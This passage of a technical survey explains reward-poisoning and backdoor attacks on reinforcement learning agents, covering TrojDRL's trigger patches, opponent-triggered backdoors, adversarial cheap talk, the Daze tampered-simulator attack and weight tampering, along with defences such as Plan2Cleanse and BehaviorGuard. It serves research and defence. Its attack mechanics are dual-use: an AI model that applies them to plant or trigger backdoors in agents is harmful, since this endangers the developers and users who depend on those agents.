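The result depends on the rule that the attacker never alters target actions. Without that rule, the attacker could succeed by raising the first state's reward for staying to 0.5, but would have to alter the reward in nearly every episode. Secretly replacing the agent's actions does not work on its own either, since in this example it produces a tie at best. The attacker can succeed by combining the two methods. Whenever the agent chooses a different action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. Rangi and colleagues proved that this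 works in any such environment without knowledge of the MDP, and that the total amount of tampering grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

One counterexample does not show how common resistant environments are. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a linear MDP, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of a set of features, is resistant. It calculates the largest margin by which the attacker could make the target policy win without altering that policy's own rewards. If the margin is positive, an attack can succeed with an amount of tampering that becomes negligible relative to the length of a long training run. For the two-state example above, the margin is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

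Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also trained a neural network to produce linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, then applied the test to those approximations. Attacks succeeded on at least 97% of the approximations classed as vulnerable and failed on at least 88% of those classed as robust. Different training runs on the same task produced approximations in both classes, so a result for one approximation may not hold for the task itself.

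### Poisoning deep agents

Most of this theory assumes a tabular or linear model and an attacker who knows a great deal. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked deep agents without knowing the learning algorithm or how the environment works. One of their attacks picks a random policy and penalizes the agent whenever its action comes close to that policy's choice. As the agent learns to avoid those actions, which in some states include the good ones, the attacker has to intervene less often.

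On the simulated one-legged hopper, an agent trained with the algorithm TD3 normally scored about 3,502. Corrupting 1% of the training steps cut the average to 159, and corrupting 2% cut it to 23. Changing rewards in a random 1% of steps left the score at 3,482. Each penalty in the attack was 25, while the gap between the best and worst policies averages about 4 per step, so a check on the size of rewards might well have caught the attack. The attack also failed in some cases, including a lunar-landing game with one variant of the DQN.

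### TrojDRL: a backdoor in Atari agents

Developers would probably notice an agent that scores 23 instead of 3,502, but they might miss one with a backdoor. In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues presented what they described as the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents during training. Their trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner of the latest frame. The poisoned agent had to play about as well as a clean one when the patch was absent, and as badly as possible when it was present. The patch also had to leave clean agents unaffected, to show that the harm came from the backdoor and not from an existing sensitivity to altered images.

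TrojDRL considers two attackers, neither of whom can change the learning algorithm or the network's architecture. The strong attacker works for a company that trains the agent for a client, and can alter states, actions and rewards. The weak attacker supplies a tampered environment in which the client trains the agent, and can alter only states and rewards. In the targeted version of the attack, the trigger is meant to make the agent take one particular action.

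The victims learned by an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates V(s), the value of a state averaged over the actor's choices. Training makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Because of this comparison, the attacker must penalize other actions as well as reward the target action. If the strong attacker forced the target action in every triggered frame and always gave a reward of +1, then, leaving later rewards aside, the critic would learn that triggered frames have a value of 1. The advantage would fall to 0, and training would stop making the target action more likely. The strong attacker therefore alternates from one triggered frame to the next, forcing the target action for a reward of +1 and then a different action for −1. This keeps V near 0 and the advantages near +1 and −1.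 The weak attacker cannot choose the actions, so it gives +1 or −1 depending on whether the agent takes the target action. Both rewards lie within the game's normal range.

In an untargeted version, the attacker forces a random action in each triggered frame and always gives a reward of +1. The agent then learns to act more or less at random when it sees the trigger.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on six Atari games. For the targeted versions, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, could be enough. Untargeted attacks needed more. With the trigger present, the agents with targeted backdoors took the target action at least 99% of the time. For Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play, the study measured how many states passed before the agent lost a life:

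| Breakout agent | Average with the trigger in every state | Average without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong targeted attack | 24 | 660 |
| Weak targeted attack | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| Clean | 723 | 613 |

About 20 states pass between bounces off the paddle, so the poisoned agents typically missed the ball almost at once. The differences in the right-hand column mean little because individual results varied widely, with standard deviations from 364 to 549. The weak attacker did nearly as well as the strong one, so a client who trains in-house is still at risk if someone else supplies the simulator. Researchers still use the attack as a baseline for newer backdoors, as in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025).

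### Defences borrowed from image classifiers

No defence against backdoors in reinforcement learning existed at the time, so Kiourti and colleagues considered three methods designed for image classifiers. The spectral signatures method removes training examples that cause unusual activity in the network's last layer and retrains the network. It needs the training data, which a client who outsourced the training may not have. Retraining is also a problem, because returning to the environment could bring in new poisoned states, and supervised training needs correct answers, which nobody has for individual moves in a game.

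Activation clustering also needs the training data. It groups inputs that lead to the same output by the activity they cause in the last layer, assuming that poisoned inputs will form their own group. It failed when the researchers tried it on a Breakout agent with a targeted backdoor. Poisoned states were too rare to form a group, and the agent seemed to choose the target action for two different reasons even on clean frames. Even when poisoned states made up 10% of the sample, they ended up inside one of the clean groups. Sorting into three groups separated them, but a defender could not have recognized this without already knowing which states were poisoned.

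Neural Cleanse needs only the finished network, so a client could use it even against the strong attacker. For each possible output, it searches for a small pattern that makes the network produce that output. On a Breakout agent with a targeted backdoor, it recovered a patch close to the real trigger, and a person inspecting the patch would probably have recognized it. It did not find the trigger of the untargeted attack. That trigger leads to a range of actions, so it does not fit a search for patterns that each produce a single action.

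## Attacks that join training and deployment, 2021 to 2026

A backdoor like TrojDRL's does no harm until its trigger appears. Anyone who learns the trigger can use it, not just the person who planted the backdoor, and a trigger that occurs in ordinary play can appear by chance. TrojDRL's attacker needed deep access to tamper with the training data and, later, to edit the victim's frames. Researchers have since found triggers that an attacker can produce from outside the victim's software, and then ways to plant the backdoor from outside as well.

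### An opponent's moves as the trigger

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) moved the trigger into the opponent's actions. (This is not the Wang group that attacked KataGo.) The victims were simulated robots in contests such as Sumo and You Shall Not Pass. A malicious developer trains a policy for a client, or offers it for download, and an opponent later activates the backdoor by standing still. The developer builds in this weakness, whereas Gleave and colleagues' adversarial policies exploited weaknesses the victim already had.

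The opponent should show the trigger only briefly, but the victim may need dozens of steps to lose. The victim's network therefore needs a memory, and because that memory fades, the victim should lose fast. An agent that does nothing can lose slowly, for example when a motionless robot blocks its opponent's path in a race. The developer therefore trains a separate policy to fail, with the reward c − R at each step, where R is the normal reward and c is a negative constant that penalizes every extra step. This policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

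The client might find an explicit rule for switching policies in the program's code, so the developer trains a single network to imitate both a winning policy and a failing one. The network learns from the recorded actions of a scripted victim that switches to the failing policy when the trigger appears. The records leave out the variable that marks the trigger, so the network has to recognize the trigger from its observations. Across four contests, the trigger cut the victim's win rate by 17% to 37%. Losses rose by only 4% to 33%, because some games became draws. Further training on normal play weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

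This developer still controls all of training, whereas the attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) only supplies an opponent for the victim to practise against. The opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it makes a fixed sequence of trigger moves. It cannot read the victim's actions directly, so a second network infers them from changes in the game. If the victim responds with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent loses on purpose until the victim has gained a set amount of reward.

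Every reward and observation in this process is genuine, and every move is legal. When triggers made up 3% of the training data, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time at its best and cut the victim's returns by 80%. Any later opponent who knows the trigger moves can activate the backdoor.

### Steering a learner through another agent

Other agents are part of a learning agent's environment, so changing their behavior can change which policy earns it the most reward. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attack that does this without a trigger. The attacker controls the victim's partner or opponent during training and tries to make the victim adopt a target policy, while changing the partner's or opponent's usual behavior as little as possible.

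In one of their examples, the other agent chooses a or b. The victim earns 1 for matching that choice, a smaller reward, say 0.6, for abstaining, and 0 for a mismatch. Normally the other agent always picks a, so the victim learns to pick a as well. If the attacker makes the other agent choose at random during training, matching earns only 0.5 on average, so the victim learns to abstain. If the other agent goes back to always picking a after training, the victim will keep abstaining and earn 0.6 instead of 1.

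With r at 0.4, the attack is impossible because, no matter how the other agent mixes its choices, either a or b will match at least half the time and beat abstaining. An attacker who could change rewards would raise r above 1. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can settle every case unless P = NP. The problem is hard because the other agent's behavior affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state. The theory assumes that the victim learns a nearly optimal response, which a deep agent may not do.

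### Control through useless messages

In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker even less influence. The attacker can only append a message to the victim's observation, like an advertiser renting a billboard that appears in footage used to train self-driving cars. The message depends only on the current state, and the rule that produces it stays fixed throughout the victim's training. The message does not obscure the rest of the observation or affect rewards or transitions, and the attacker cannot see the victim's actions or weights.

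The messages have no effect on a learner that stores its policy in a table. Each state always comes with the same message, so the table has one relevant entry per state whatever the message says. The proof assumes only that the table starts with no preference between messages. A neural network lacks this protection because it uses the same weights for every state, so an update for one state can worsen its behavior in another.

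Lu and colleagues searched for harmful messages by training many victims from scratch, scoring each set of messages by the result, varying the best sets and repeating the process. For Cartpole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, this took about 8.4 million victims and two hours on four graphics processors. An attacker without access to the victim therefore still needs a simulator of the victim's task.

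In Cartpole, two other control tasks and a simplified Breakout, victims that trained with the harmful messages earned much less reward than those that received only zeros. Unlike the false frames in Behzadan and Munir's Pong attack, the messages cannot make the task harder, so the harm must come from their effect on the network's learning. In Cartpole, weight updates from early in a game conflicted with updates from later in the game. The same search could also find messages that helped victims learn faster.

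In a second experiment, the attacker used one set of messages to prepare the victim during training and another to steer it afterwards. In the Reacher task, the victim learns to move a robot arm to a blue circle, and the attacker then tries to make it reach for a yellow one. The attacker did nearly as well as an agent trained to control the arm directly, although it had never practised on that victim. Reacher victims trained with random messages instead were harder to steer, even for an attacker that could practise on the finished policy. Lu and colleagues suggest that developers remove inputs an outsider could control, but developers would need to know which inputs those are.

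### A backdoor planted by a simulator

Most work on backdoors has assumed an attacker who can alter rewards. SleeperNets (2024) inspects completed training episodes before changing their rewards, so it can account for the agent's later results. Adversarial inception (2025) keeps its false rewards within a limit and also falsifies actions, using the true rewards to identify which actions worked well. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes researchers behind both attacks, notes that reaching the stored training experience often requires malware with direct access to the training machine's memory.

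Daze, a new attack, needs only a tampered simulator. Common robot simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the user's own code calculates the reward. The attacker therefore neither sees nor changes rewards, and does not know what task the user will choose. Daze relies on random actions being a poor strategy for nearly any task.

After each normal step, the simulator adds the trigger to the next state with a small probability β. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out, but returns the same state without the trigger and lets the agent choose again. If the agent does anything else, the simulator "dazes" it by replacing its actions with random ones for several steps. The robot stumbles, and the user's own code gives it a low reward. For continuous actions, such as motor forces, the number of random steps is proportional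 to how far the action is from the target. With the setting used in the simulated tasks, an action that misses the target by 0.5 leads to four random steps.

The agent therefore receives no penalty for the target action during training, however dangerous that action would be in reality. An agent that learns to accelerate when it sees the trigger, for example, never experiences the resulting crash. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, if random actions are never part of an optimal policy, every optimal policy in the tampered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears. Without the trigger, such a policy is also optimal for the original task. Deep agents do not always find an optimal policy, so the proof does not guarantee that the attack will succeed in practice.

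The experiments compared Daze with versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets in five simulated tasks with continuous actions. In three of them, the trigger was an artificial flag in the state and appeared 1% of the time. The other two used depth-camera images and a trigger in the scene.

| Task | Daze success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | Normal return with Daze | Normal return, unpoisoned |
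|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

An attack counted as successful here if the agent's action came within 0.2 of the target. SleeperNets did better in Intersection, but the agent's normal return fell to 158.6, which a developer would probably notice. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both older attacks to continuous actions, which may partly explain their low scores. In four Atari games, where no adaptation was necessary, SleeperNets succeeded every time and Daze 97.6% to 99.9% of the time. Daze's main advantage is therefore that it needs less access.

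The group then moved the Intersection and Waiter policies to real robots. When the trigger was present, a wheeled robot that normally let another robot pass accelerated into a collision, and a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues describe these as the first backdoors in reinforcement learning to cause harmful behavior on robot hardware. The hardware evidence is mainly demonstrations, including speed recordings from two runs. The success rates in the table come from simulation.

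Defenses that compare an agent's behavior with clean training data do not help if that data comes from the simulator. The tampering is also hard to detect during training, because developers often vary a simulator's images and physics to prepare a policy for the real world. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they warn that inspection can miss an attack.

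### When the attacker controls only one sensor

An attacker who places a trigger in the physical world may reach only some of a robot's sensors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers by a camera image and 36 distance readings from a laser scanner. A printed patch on the floor changes the image but not the laser readings, which vary between runs. A policy that has learned to react to one exact patch may not react when those readings are unfamiliar.

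The attack therefore trains the policy on many versions of the patch. A diffusion model generates them, and the training program varies their size and brightness and sometimes covers part of them. The program inserts patches only at the 5% of training steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because those steps influence learning most. Training took place in simulation and testing on the physical robot.

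Without the patch, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. With the patch, it carried out the attacker's chosen behavior, such as turning or driving at an obstacle, in 83.5% of trials. With the same share of poisoned steps, TrojDRL succeeded in 34.5% and SleeperNets in 21.3%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one, their attack's success rate fell to 43.4%. Tripling the share of poisoned steps raised the success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the patch.

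These results depend on more access than the paper's threat model gives the attacker, who can only add patches to a small part of the training data. The training procedure also includes a separate update that pushes the policy directly towards the target action. An attacker who only altered images could not add that update, and it may account for part of the lead over the older attacks. The experiments show that a backdoor can work through one of several sensors, but they do not show that an attacker could plant it by altering images alone.

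### Between training and use

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes two attacks on the software supply chain. In the first, the attacker tampers with a shared software component that handles the agent's experience during training. If the developer uses the same component again, an agent retrained from scratch also learns the backdoor.

In the second attack, the attacker changes the weights of a finished policy and redistributes it. The attack needs no training data and takes minutes of computing. In six Atari games, the altered agents took the target action at least 99% of the time when the trigger appeared. Two existing defences restored Pong agents with a TrojDRL backdoor to scores of about 20, but left the agents with altered weights at about −20. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* attributes this failure to the defences' focus on what the agent observes.

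Tampering with finished weights makes a lasting change to the victim but does not act through its learning, so it is neither a test-time nor a training-time attack. A survey that sorts attacks only into these two categories has no place for it, although a client who downloads policies may be more exposed to it than to poisoned rewards.

Agents that keep learning after release also blur the division between training-time and test-time attacks. A chatbot that learns from its users' reactions is training during every conversation, so one false input can do both immediate and lasting harm. Freezing the weights would prevent the lasting harm, but the agent would no longer adapt. Periodic updates, such as those for self-driving cars, delay any lasting harm until the next release, so a developer can check the collected data and test the new policy first.

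### Defences in 2026

A client who receives a finished policy may have no access to its weights or training data. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for this situation that needs only a simulator and the ability to run the policy. The defence acts as the opponent and searches for sequences of moves that sharply reduce the agent's reward. It builds a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the branches that have done the most harm so far.

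Chen and colleagues compared Plan2Cleanse with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a network to find triggers. In a race between simulated humanoids, Plan2Cleanse found a trigger in 99.7% of attempts and PolicyCleanse in 60.9%. With four-legged robots, the rates were 94.6% and 59.5%, but random moves also found a trigger 58.6% of the time, so that backdoor was easy to set off. The largest difference came in a simulated mobile network with backdoors that rarely responded to their triggers, where Plan2Cleanse succeeded 73.5% of the time and PolicyCleanse 12.1%. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies, but it can still miss rare triggers because it cannot try every sequence.

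Once the agent is in use, Plan2Cleanse checks for moves close to the triggers it has found. When it detects one, it simulates several alternatives to the agent's action and substitutes the best. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean humanoid won 47.0%, so part of the gain probably comes from planning ahead, which would help any agent. On the four-legged robot, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3%, less than PolicyCleanse's 40.3%. Each replacement takes about 2,000 simulated steps on these robots and about 50 in the mobile network, where the delay averaged 26 milliseconds.

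Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, avoid searching for triggers altogether. Their method looks for unusual action probabilities, on the theory that a backdoor distorts these slightly even when it is inactive. In single-agent tasks, it calculates a drift score at each step:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

Here p is the probability the agent gives to action k, and μ and σ are that probability's mean and standard deviation in clean runs. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If an action normally has a probability of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rise to 0.6 adds about 4.5 to the score. After five high scores in a row, half the time BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's action with the most typical action at the same point in clean runs. It does not check that the game is in a similar state, so the replacement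 may not suit the situation.

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on Atari games, robot contests and cooperative tasks. In Breakout, a TrojDRL trigger cut the score from 445.3 to 33.1, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 517.8. In Sumo, BackdooRL's trigger cut the win rate from 33.0% to 15.9%, and the defence raised it to 36.6%. BehaviorGuard also fully restored performance against attacks that keep false rewards within limits, as adversarial inception does. Two older defences that reconstruct triggers recovered only 64% and 72% of the lost performance. Calibration and 1,000 test games took 35 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for the slower of those two defences.

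BehaviorGuard needs a reliable record of clean behavior and may need recalibration when the agent meets new opponents. Yu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who deliberately keep the drift small. In a Daze attack, the simulator plants the backdoor. If the client has no other simulator, it cannot trust Plan2Cleanse's simulated games or any clean runs recorded in that simulator for BehaviorGuard. The client would need a second simulator from another source, or records from the real world.
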